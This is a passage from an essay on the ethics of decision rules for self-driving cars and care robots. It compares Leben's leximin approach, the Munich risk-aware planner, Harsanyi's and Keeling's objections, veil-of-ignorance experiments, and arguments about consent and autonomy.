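Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties and α is the angle between them. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kilograms. Her velocity changes by 13.3 metres per second and the car's by only 0.7. A second formula turns the change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

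H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury, estimated separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constants come from American crash records, and c_area reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

The Munich planner leaves out age, gender and quality of life, partly to comply with ethics guidelines and the law. Leben lets his car use age because it affects survival, so the two approaches would treat a frail pedestrian differently. The Munich planner also has no information on how many people are in another vehicle, so it seems to count a full bus as one road user. Leben would estimate the number of occupants and give each a separate harm value.

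The planner then scores each path on four considerations:

- **Total risk:** the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** the average gap between any two road users' risks.
- **Worst case:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

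The car adds the first three with weights, subtracts the fourth, and prefers the path with the lowest result.

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Leben helped to examine, uses three cases to show why no single consideration is enough. In each case, two people each face a probability of collision and a harm if it happens. The last column shows the choice that results from weighting the first three considerations equally.

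| Option A | Option B | Total risk | Equality | Worst case | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one, no risk for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | A | B | B | B |
| Certain harm of 1.0 for each | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one, no risk for the other | B | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | B | B | A | A |

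Geisslinger expects many people to find B intuitive in every case. The combined rule favours A in the third, and many people might too, since B gives both people in that case an even chance of the worst possible harm. But the worst-case consideration would favour A even if that chance were one in a million, because it ignores probability. Raising the harm to a power doesn't change this, since the worst possible harm is scored as 1, and 1 to any power is 1. Leben, by contrast, wants a car to weigh likelihood as well as damage.

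A less obvious fault is that the equality consideration can favor a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose that on one path a cyclist's risk is 0.02 and the car's passenger's is 0.01, while on another both risks are 0.02. The greatest possible harm is the same on both. With equal weights, the first path scores 0.015 for average risk plus 0.01 for the gap, a total of 0.025. The second scores 0.02 plus 0. The car takes the second path because its score is lower, which doubles the passenger's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The same kind of failure led Leben to abandon Maximin+. Leaving responsibility aside, the designers can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

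Geisslinger and colleagues meant the responsibility discount to give less weight to a rule-breaker's risk without ever making that risk desirable. But their formula can make it desirable, because it averages the risks over all road users without averaging the discounts. With four road users, a rule-breaker's risk adds a quarter of its value to the score and a discount of one half subtracts half of its value. Lower scores are better, so the car would improve its score by endangering him. The thesis corrects the formula by averaging the discounts as well.

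The planner has a risk ceiling. It sorts paths into those that are physically impossible, lead to a collision, exceed the ceiling, or are valid, and chooses from the best group that contains any paths. Among valid paths, it also considers comfort and speed, but if no path is valid, it considers only risk. A car behind a cyclist therefore stays there if overtaking would exceed the ceiling, even if its passenger is late.

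Leben's sketch for cars lacks this protection. He imagines the destination pulling the car forward and possible harms pushing it away, and he accepts that a strong enough pull could overcome the push. The ceiling is a clear improvement, though the researchers don't specify its value. It also applies to each manoeuvre separately, so it doesn't limit the risk that builds up over a long journey.

### What happened in simulation

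Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted the considerations equally, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each kind of road user.

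| Road users | Highest risks, compared with the selfish planner |
|---|---|
| The self-driving car | Similar |
| Everyone else | Significantly lower |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Lower still, though they still faced more risk than others |

Both planners that accounted for risk did better for every group than the one that did not. IEAI, the Munich AI ethics institute that funded the work, said in summary that cyclists and other vulnerable road users face higher risks from selfish cars.

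The crashes that occurred in the simulation support this less well, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the mixed and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the advantage for cyclists still appears mainly in the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce. Comparing these two planners also doesn't test Leben's prediction, because a planner that minimised total risk would also have protected cyclists better than a selfish one.

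Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested a different planner in 683 scenarios. They criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view, when the same encounter can be riskier for one party than for the other. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Munich harm formula does give a driver and a pedestrian different harms from the same crash. But its collision probabilities are based on the car's predictions of what others will do, and don't reflect whether a driver who has the car in her blind spot knows what it is about to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published comment arguing that the Munich principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

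Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to each of the other drivers. In one merging scenario, the car moved into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a wider gap when they couldn't. The researchers set these predictability levels by hand, and the other vehicles again did not react.

Researchers compared a car that minimised only its own risk, one that minimised only other people's, and one that minimised the average of the two. Compared with the first, the averaging car took on 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. It was only slightly slower, covering at most 1.2 percent less distance at T-junctions.

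The wholly altruistic car produced the most risk overall. It put its own passengers in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the averaging car did. It also covered up to 11 percent less distance at T-junctions. These results are good evidence for counting everyone's risk, including the passenger's. They don't particularly support leximin, because the averaging car gave no extra weight to the person in the most danger.

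## Whether impartial people would choose this rule

Leben recommends leximin because he thinks self-interested people would choose it if they did not know who they would be. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* assumes this claim, following Rawls. Economists and philosophers have disputed the claim since the 1970s, and psychologists have tested versions of it on thousands of people. If it is false, designers need another reason to build leximin into a machine.

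### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices. He argued that the original position has unusual features that make so much caution reasonable, and Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, sets them out:

- The parties do not know the probabilities they would need to maximise their expected benefit.
- They care very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
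- Other rules could lead to institutions that people would find intolerable.

Rawls illustrated the idea with three choices whose results depend on unpredictable circumstances. The main figures below are his amounts of goods. The figures in brackets are what Hubin suggests those goods might be worth to someone who needs about 5 units for a decent life and cares little about having more.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
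|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | −7 (−7) | 8 (5.3) | 12 (5.7) |
| Second choice | −8 (−8) | 7 (5.2) | 14 (5.9) |
| Third choice | 5 (5) | 6 (5.1) | 8 (5.3) |

Maximin selects the third choice because its worst result is 5. This choice gives up almost nothing of value in good circumstances and prevents a disaster in bad ones, though it looks overcautious if we compare the amounts of goods instead of what they are worth. Hubin agrees that such a choice is reasonable, provided that the chance of disaster is not negligible.

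The conditions fit a crash badly. Leben's algorithm uses probabilities of survival, and the veil hides only which of the people involved someone is. If a car must endanger either four pedestrians or one passenger, someone who does not know which of the five she is can reasonably assume a one-in-five chance of being any one of them. Rawls's parties know much less, because they do not know what their society is like or how many people hold each position in it.

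Hubin rejects equal odds as a general answer to ignorance, because they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing the crash by roles would give a one-in-two chance of being the passenger. But there is a good reason to divide it by people here, since each of the five has a life to lose. Even someone who refused to use probabilities would not have to choose maximin, because maximax, which picks the action with the best possible result, doesn't need them either.

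A crash also fails the condition that people care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum. In Leben's example, the worst-placed people have a 0.05 chance of survival if the car goes straight on, and anyone guaranteed only that would care about getting a better chance. Maximin also cannot prevent an intolerable result when every action may kill someone because, as Hubin points out, a decision rule cannot create new options.

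A care robot with one patient comes closer. If treatment would at worst cause some discomfort, but the patient could die if the robot waits, the robot gives up little by being cautious. But it would reach the same decision by weighing the probabilities.

The conditions fit best when a robot hands out supplies to stranded people and has enough to keep all of them alive. Even then, they do not single out maximin. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested guaranteeing everyone the minimum and then maximising total benefit, and Hubin finds nothing in Rawls's reasons that rules this out. Those reasons support leximin's tie-break even less. Leximin ranks (5, 6, 8) above (5, 5, 36), giving up 28 units for one person so that another gains 1, although everyone gets the minimum of 5 either way.

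Hubin also doubts that there is a minimum above which people stop caring about getting more. Few Americans would say a $5,000 raise is barely better than a $500 one, and someone who hopes to win the America's Cup needs far more money than a scholar does. No robot could guarantee a minimum high enough to satisfy every plan of life, and many people would happily risk a little to get more than the minimum it could guarantee.

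### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi used a choice behind a veil before Rawls did, and he thought it led to a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there the next day to take it. The worst result of taking it is dying in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the Chicago job.

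Harsanyi calls this highly irrational, and adds that by the same reasoning she could never cross a street or get married. He recommends weighing each result by its probability, as ordinary air passengers in effect do. He accepts that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but argues that this is true only when weighing the probabilities would lead to much the same choice.

The example is not a counterexample to Leben's engine, because the engine already weighs harms by their likelihood. It would count the flight as a tiny loss of survival and the dull job as a larger loss of opportunity, so it would select the flight for her.

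The engine also does better than Rawls's principle in Harsanyi's next example. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Harsanyi objects that Rawls's principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is worse off. If Leben's engine measured losses in QALYs, it would give the drug to the patient who stood to lose decades.

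But this leaves an inconsistency in Leben's theory. He considers how likely each result is when he values one person's prospects, but when he compares several people, he ignores how likely someone behind the veil is to be each of them. A self-interested person has no obvious reason to treat these two kinds of uncertainty differently, since she could die either because she turns out to be in a dangerous position or because she is unlucky in a safer one.

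Harsanyi's alternative treats them alike. If n people are affected, a person behind the veil has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so her expected benefit is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where each U is how well one person's life goes under the action. This is the average, so she should choose the action that makes the average as high as possible. The table applies this to the crash with four pedestrians, assuming that anyone the car avoids is sure to survive.

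| | Car goes straight on | Car swerves into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian's chance of survival | 0.05 | 1 |
| Passenger's chance of survival | 1 | 0.01 |
| Worst chance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average chance | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Under leximin, the car drives into the pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would then have a 24 percent chance of surviving, compared with 80 percent if the car swerved, so it is hard to see why she would agree to leximin.

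The choice would be the same even if people behind the veil were more cautious than an average allows, as a defender of Rawls could say they would be. Each person has only two possible results, living and dying, so anyone who would rather live should choose the higher chance of living, however much she dislikes risk.

Caution matters when some losses are larger than others. A cautious person with equal odds of being anyone would accept a slightly larger total loss to avoid the chance of suffering a terrible loss themselves. The formula in the previous section, which raises each loss to a power before adding, describes this preference. A designer can therefore give extra weight to large losses within Harsanyi's framework. Leximin corresponds to unlimited caution, which is much harder to attribute to ordinary self-interest.

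Rawls based a different defence on Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. He thought that passing over one person because another would benefit more breaks this principle. Harsanyi answers that we treat a person merely as a means only if we use his body or abilities, and perhaps his property, and that denying him a resource he had no prior claim to does not use him in this way. If it did, refusing someone what he badly needs in order to give another person a trivial benefit would be even worse.

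That seems right for a rescue robot with one free seat. It is a less complete answer for a car, because the car injures the person it steers into. He can object to being injured even though the car isn't using him for anything.

### Keeling's objections

The philosopher Geoff Keeling raises two objections aimed directly at Leben's rule for cars. One is that it gives priority to a tiny improvement for the worst-off person over huge gains for others. Suppose a car can take either of two paths that affect ten people:

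| | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of survival | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Each of the other nine people's chance of survival | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Expected number of survivors | 8.92 | 0.11 |

Leximin selects the second path. That path raises one person's chance of survival by a thousandth but almost certainly kills nine people who would otherwise almost certainly have lived.

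This preference violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. Continuity requires that for some probability p, she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. So however bad A is, she must be willing to accept a small enough chance of it to get C instead of B.

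Here A is a 0.010 chance of survival, B is 0.011 and C is 0.990. A person who wants to survive is indifferent when

p × 0.010 + (1 − p) × 0.990 = 0.011

which makes p about 0.999. She should therefore take the gamble unless she is nearly certain to end up with A. On the first path, her chance of ending up with A is only one in ten. Someone who follows maximin has no point of indifference. She rejects the gamble if there is any chance of A at all and accepts it only when that chance is exactly zero.

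Leben could reject continuity, which can be reasonable when two goods differ in kind. A person might refuse to risk her political freedom for any amount of money, however small the risk. But a 0.010 chance of survival and a 0.011 chance differ only in degree, and nobody would give up nearly everything to move from 0.010 to 0.011.

Keeling's other objection is that survival is a primary good but a probability of survival may not be. Leben has the parties compare gambles over a good, rather than shares of goods as Rawls does. Leben might reply that a good chance of survival is useful for almost any plan of life. But people want that chance only because they want to survive, so they have reason to treat it like any other gamble.

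The distinction can reverse the car's choice. If the car went straight on, two or more of the four pedestrians would die in over 999 cases out of 1,000, assuming that their chances are independent. If it swerved into the wall, at most the passenger would die. Leximin would therefore nearly always require swerving if the outcomes were known in advance. When only the probabilities are known, leximin requires driving into the pedestrians. The designers would be building a car that almost always does the opposite of what its own rule would require if the outcomes were known.

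*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) argues for favouring the worst-off without relying on gambling behind a veil of ignorance. It bases Rawls's principle on reciprocity and on what one can justify to each person, taking into account whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. This looks like a better basis for Leben's concern with individual losses, but it does not seem to support leximin in Keeling's kind of case. Each of the nine could complain that the second path lowered her chance of survival by 0.979, while the tenth could complain that the first path lowered his by 0.001.

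### Fair decisions and a fair whole

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, but philosophers disagree about what belongs to it. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* says some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies. It says others decide by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. A crash rule in every car on the road might be part of the basic structure under the second view, but that would not justify applying maximin to each crash.

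The reason is that maximin does not add up. Suppose a care robot divides its help between two residents, Ann and Ben, on two days:

| | Uneven option: Ann / Ben | Even option: Ann / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
| Tuesday | 9 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Total | 11 / 11 | 6 / 6 |

Leximin selects the even option each day because the worse-off resident gets 3 units instead of 2. Each resident ends up with 6 units over the two days when each could have had 11. A robot that applied the same rule to the two days together would choose the uneven options.

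Nothing can make up for a person's death, but the risks she faces do add up over time. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that whether a policy on self-driving cars is in a person's interest depends on her risk when society adopts it, rather than on whether she later has an accident. Suppose one crash rule would lead to 3,000 deaths a year in a population of 300 million and another to 4,000. If everyone walks, cycles and rides in cars about equally often, each person's annual risk of death is 1 in 100,000 under the first rule and 1 in 75,000 under the second. The first rule is better for everyone, including the worst-off, so even a committed follower of Rawls should want the cars to minimise deaths.

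People do not share the risks equally. Someone who can't afford a car faces the dangers of crossing the road without the benefits of driving. Maximin for society as a whole would therefore give pedestrians some extra protection because of their risk over a lifetime, which a system that evaluates only a single crash cannot measure. Leben predicts that his rule might cause fewer fatal collisions than a utilitarian one. If a simulation confirmed this, it would be a better argument for the rule than any he derives from the original position.

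### What people choose in experiments

Researchers have also recorded what people choose behind something like a veil of ignorance. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked small groups to discuss how to distribute income and agree unanimously on a principle before a random draw decided each member's income. They tested Rawls's predictions that people would reach agreement and that they would choose the principle that does best for the worst-off.

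The groups did reach agreement, but they overwhelmingly chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This is close to Hare's suggestion. Participants apparently cared about the worst-off person's income without giving it absolute priority.

Later experiments with income had mostly similar results. Teng, Yang and Wang review them and find little support for Rawls's principle. Only 13.7 percent of participants acted on it in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, and 9 percent did in a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues. *Decisions behind the veil* also let participants choose fair equality of opportunity, which they widely supported but ranked below utilitarianism.

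Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 people, using life-and-death dilemmas and a real choice between charities. In one dilemma, a version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want out of pure self-interest. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living. When they later judged the ordinary version, they were more likely than the other participants to approve of pushing.

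In one of the experiments, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could kill either nine pedestrians or its one passenger. Participants behind the veil imagined having a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. A comparison group did the same exercise with a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The veil group was more likely to accept a car programmed to minimise deaths. Since both groups had to imagine being in different positions and work with probabilities, Huang and colleagues conclude that impartiality caused the difference.

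The team repeated the exercise with ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the scenario, a hospital had one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old. Whoever received it would live to 80. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people, 61 percent of those who had first reasoned behind the veil thought giving it to the younger patient was acceptable, compared with 53 percent of the others. Among participants aged 60 or over, the figures were 62 percent and 33 percent.

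In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take these findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right. The findings are weaker evidence against leximin than they appear. In the trolley and car cases, everyone at risk stands to lose their life, and when the largest losses tie, leximin also saves the larger group. In the ventilator case, the older patient would lose 15 years and the younger one 55, so leximin also favours the younger patient. It still does if we compare the ages at which they would die.

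The results do count against Leben's earlier rule, Maximin+, which would require a coin toss between the passenger and the nine pedestrians. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* also counts against that rule. In this survey, an overwhelming majority of the public chose to send a lifeboat to five people instead of one.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to Leben's subject, and it appears to support him. The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from fields, some much richer than others. The other three members were really computer programs. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as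 many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

The veil made people more likely to help the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the first study, it multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3, though with only 209 people in the analysis, the true figure could be from about 3 to 38. In the two largest studies, it multiplied the odds by 2.6 and 2.2. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts to show what each principle did.

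Many participants also stood by their choice when it went against their interests. In the second study, the researchers gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by it, 66 percent of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others did so.

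These findings seem to contradict the income experiments, but much of the conflict comes from the options each study offered. Frohlich and colleagues included a guaranteed minimum combined with a high average, while Weidinger and colleagues offered only the two extremes. Someone who wanted a minimum for everyone would probably have chosen to help the disadvantaged, because the other principle guaranteed no minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles next.

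The harvest game also started with an unfair distribution of fields that the assistant could help to correct, whereas the people in the trolley and car dilemmas begin as equals. Participants in the trolley case answered a question about self-interest after being shown the odds, while those in the harvest game chose a principle for a group, which may have led them to think more about fairness.

Participants' stated reasons support this. In the first harvest study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 percent. The first figure is probably too high, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who had just helped the disadvantaged had an obvious reason to mention fairness.

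*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) provides better evidence. Participants chose how to distribute wealth in a group without knowing their own place in it. They also chose investments that carried the same risks for them but affected no one else. If only their attitudes to risk had determined how they distributed wealth, the two sets of choices should have matched. But their preferences about how to share wealth were independent of their attitudes to risk.

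This is a difficulty for Leben's argument, which relies on self-interest. If real people help the disadvantaged because they already believe it is fair, their choices are evidence about their moral beliefs, not about what a self-interested person would choose. Those beliefs also differ between people. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises an experiment in which participants stated their moral views behind a veil. They became less selfish but more divided between rival ideas of fairness.

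None of the dilemmas described above tests the case that would best distinguish leximin from its rivals, in which one person could lose slightly more than each of many others. The closest evidence so far comes from the income experiments, which suggest that most people would protect a minimum for everyone and then give weight to how many people are affected.

### Approximating an agreement

In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism, which still bases decisions on agreement but doesn't commit machines to one rule. They argue that an AI system should do what the people affected would agree to under the right conditions. Because obtaining that agreement, or even working it out, usually takes a lot of time and resources, the system should approximate it with a set of shortcuts, putting in more effort when it has time and the decision is important.

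For example, a car with half a second to decide could follow a stored rule, while a hospital robot with ten minutes could consider what each patient might reasonably accept. A machine could use leximin as one possible shortcut when comparing a death with a bruise, where it works well, and switch to another method when the losses are nearly equal.

This is more flexible than Leben's engine, but a shortcut is good only if its results are close to those of the agreement it replaces. To check that, designers need to know what people would agree to, and Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about this. A designer who sided with Rawls would consider the car's decision to hit four pedestrians a good approximation, while one who sided with Harsanyi would consider it a serious error.

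Car designers have years to work through thousands of possible crashes before choosing the rule to store. They could also ask the public about these cases, including the ones with unequal losses that the experiments left out. For crashes in which only survival is at stake, designers already have a good reason to store a rule that maximises the average chance of survival, because a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone involved would choose it.

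## The objection from personal autonomy

Even if designers gave the care robot the best possible default, the unconscious woman could still complain when she woke that nobody had asked her. Her complaint amounts to this argument:

1. A person's own consent is what makes it permissible to act on her body or her plans.
2. A machine that follows a default acts without her consent.
3. What she would have agreed to is not something she has agreed to.
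4. The machine therefore wrongs her, even when it benefits her.

The claim about what she would have agreed to comes from Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), which objects to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one, because nobody has agreed to anything. The same seems true of consent. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) explains the worry by comparing hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

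### Consent as evidence and as permission

Leben's consent update treats what a person says as evidence of what she prefers. But if consent is only evidence, a machine that already has excellent evidence of her preferences doesn't need to ask her.

Suppose a woman has wanted a hip replacement for two years. She has saved up for it and told her daughter she can't wait, but she hasn't yet agreed to the operation. While she is under anaesthetic for a minor procedure, a surgical robot that has a record of all this replaces her hip, and the operation goes perfectly. The robot knew what she wanted, but it had no right to operate because the decision was hers.

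Leben could reply that she also wanted the robot to ask her, so it was wrong about her preferences. People do have such preferences. Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it in his absence, presumably because he thinks that lending it is up to him. A machine that treated his wish to be asked as one more preference would override it whenever somebody needed the book badly enough.

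The bioethicist Dan Brock made a similar point about nurses in a 1980 essay, reprinted in *Ethics and the Health Care Professions*. If a stranger gave you an injection in the street, you would object that she had no right to, even if it did you good. Brock thinks a patient may tell her nurse to do whatever seems best or insist on approving every detail. In both cases, authority over the treatment starts with the patient.

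Leben seems to rely on permission too. He says we obviously don't want a robot to start sedating a patient as soon as it discovers that she needs her appendix removed. But the earlier rule for when to ask, p × L > C, treats an answer purely as information. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that she would refuse, unwanted surgery would be a loss of 60 units to her, and waiting for her answer would be a loss of 1. The expected loss from not asking is then only 0.06, so under the rule the robot should sedate her without asking. If that is as plainly wrong as Leben thinks, asking must do more than gather information.

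People can also permit something without much wanting it. *Medical Education* (2004) describes Dax Cowart, a burn patient whose doctors treated him despite his refusals. His surgeons, however, would not operate unless he consented or a court found him incompetent, and two psychiatrists judged that he could decide for himself. He finally agreed because he thought surgery was the fastest way out of the hospital. His agreement was poor evidence that he wanted the operation, but it gave the surgeons the permission they had lacked. Cowart's consent fits the description in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020), which calls consent both extremely important and often suspicious.

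Most people seem to think of consent as permission rather than as evidence of what a person values. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities' *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports studies in which ordinary people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of making her own decisions, even when the decision was irrational or didn't reflect her real values. Such a decision is bad evidence of what she values, so they can't have been treating her consent as evidence of her values.

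The premise about consent therefore holds for people who can answer, but not for everyone, because it would forbid a passer-by from bandaging a stranger who has fainted. Something other than consent has to justify treating the stranger.

### People who have already agreed to something

The premise that a default operates without consent is not always true either. Brock admits that patients rarely negotiate with their nurses. Patients make an agreement with a doctor or a hospital, and most of its terms are implicit and come from professional codes, the law and what people generally expect from health care.

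A woman who takes a care robot into her home, knowing that it gives emergency treatment, has arguably agreed to that treatment in the same way. Her consent is then actual, even if she never stated it. This also explains why Leben can allow robots to change a patient's sheets, empty her bedpan or filter her water without asking each time. His own explanation is that these services don't harm her health, but a stranger would need permission to change her sheets even though that doesn't harm her health either.

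Implicit terms cover only what people know such robots do, not a procedure that the manufacturer mentions on page forty of a contract. If the woman's son installed the robot without telling her, she has not agreed to any terms. A pedestrian also does not agree to a car's crash rule by walking beside a road.

### What hypothetical consent can do

When people have agreed to nothing, the defender of a default has to appeal to what they would have agreed to. This appeal faces another difficulty besides Dworkin's objection. If the unconscious woman would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself, and mentioning consent adds nothing. Enoch replies that she might accept it out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family, obedience to doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and that her doctor may not need to know which.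 It could be enough for the doctor that she would accept.

Enoch then compares five patients who need a transfusion to live:

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's view of giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no special beliefs | Would accept | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse out of fear | Permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse on religious grounds | Unsure, but more troubling |
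| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses out of fear | Unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses on religious grounds | Unsure, but more troubling than for the frightened patient |

He argues that fear and faith differ because the believer identifies with her refusal and wants to be someone who refuses, while the frightened man may see his fear as an obstacle he would love to be rid of. Overriding her is therefore an attack on who she is in a way that overriding him is not. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, since we can suppose that neither patient would refuse if fully rational. Later gratitude doesn't explain it either, because the believer might also be content afterwards.

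Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word about something, and non-alienation is living by one's own deepest values. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest values, but what goes on his dinner is still his decision.

Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because treating a person as she would want respects her values even if she has said nothing. But it cannot serve sovereignty, which depends on what a person actually decides. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's, his daughter has to follow it even if he would decide differently in another state of mind.

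This supports Leben's default less than it might seem to. Enoch considers what a person would accept under conditions that bring out her deepest commitments, but the veil of ignorance hides those commitments. Someone behind the veil accepts the transfusion whether or not she is a Christian Scientist, so her agreement doesn't show that the treatment fits her values. The robot has only a statistical guess about what those values are. If one patient in 500 would refuse blood on principle, transfusing unconscious patients respects the values of 499 and violates those of one. A robot that can't tell which patient would refuse should still give the transfusions, but respecting the values of the other 499 doesn't answer that patient's complaint.

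Enoch thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once the patient is unconscious. That seems right in an emergency, because treatment that keeps her alive to make later decisions can't wait until she wakes. But unconscious people don't lose their say. Nobody may tattoo a woman just because she is asleep, since the tattoo can wait. This argument covers only what cannot wait, so a robot that is stopping a patient's bleeding may not replace her hip at the same time.

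### When doing nothing needs a defence too

The woman did not agree to lie untreated on the floor either, so if lack of consent ruled out treating her, it would apparently rule out leaving her there as well. Leben similarly thinks that every option in a rescue violates somebody's rights or consent.

As it stands, this reply would let a robot defend any operation by pointing out that the patient had never agreed to go without it. People normally need permission to act on someone's body but not to leave that person alone, which is why Brock's stranger doesn't need your consent to keep her syringe in her bag.

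The reply works when the machine already has the person in its care. If a woman relies on a care robot, standing still would fail her, as it would if a nurse did it, so inaction needs justification as well as action. The reply also works when the machine will injure somebody whatever it does. Every path open to the car on the wet road injures at least one of the two pedestrians, so it could never satisfy a demand for both pedestrians' consent.

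Even then, the reply shows only that lack of consent doesn't settle what to do. It gives no reason to treat rather than wait, or to steer towards one pedestrian rather than the other, and it fails if the machine had time to ask. Leben also overstates the reply in the case of the flooded building, since a robot that carries out one group does nothing to the bodies of the other. The people left behind may have a complaint about fairness, but not about consent.

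### The traveller on the wrong train

The hardest cases for a theory of consent are those in which someone refuses help because of a mistake. Leben discusses a man called Bill, who is travelling to New York for a meeting that will decide his career. You see him heading for the Boston train. The platform is too noisy for shouting, and when you grab him and try to show him his mistake, he yells at you to let go. You can let him board or drag him to the right train.

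Leben credits the case to Alvin Goldman in 1970, but the essay is by Alan Goldman. *A Broader Critique of Alan Goldman's Value Orderings* (2020) notes that the essay comes from his 1980 book *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics*.

Most of the hundreds of students Leben has surveyed would drag Bill to the New York train, and many say he'll thank them later. Leben argues that a robot should let him go, because moving Bill would restrict his mobility, a primary good, for the sake of getting to New York, a secondary good, and Bill has not agreed to the exchange.

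This is weak on Leben's own terms. Bill would lose his mobility for a minute or two, but missing a meeting that decides his career is surely a loss of opportunity, which is also a primary good. The evidence about his preferences also favours the students, since he has said where he wants to go. His yell shows that he doesn't want anyone to grab him, not that he wants to go to Boston. If consent were only evidence of what he wants, the robot should put him on the New York train. Leben's verdict makes sense only if Bill's refusal withholds permission.

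Leben reads Goldman as thinking it obvious that we should leave Bill alone, but *Reading SAL*, Rorty's course notes (2009), gives a different impression. In Rorty's summary, Goldman allows interference when someone departs from his own choice solely because of ignorance, fear, carelessness or something similar, and harm will result. Bill seems to meet these conditions. Goldman was criticising doctors who assume that every patient puts health and long life first. Leben's default starts from much the same assumption, which makes it awkward for Leben to rely on Goldman.

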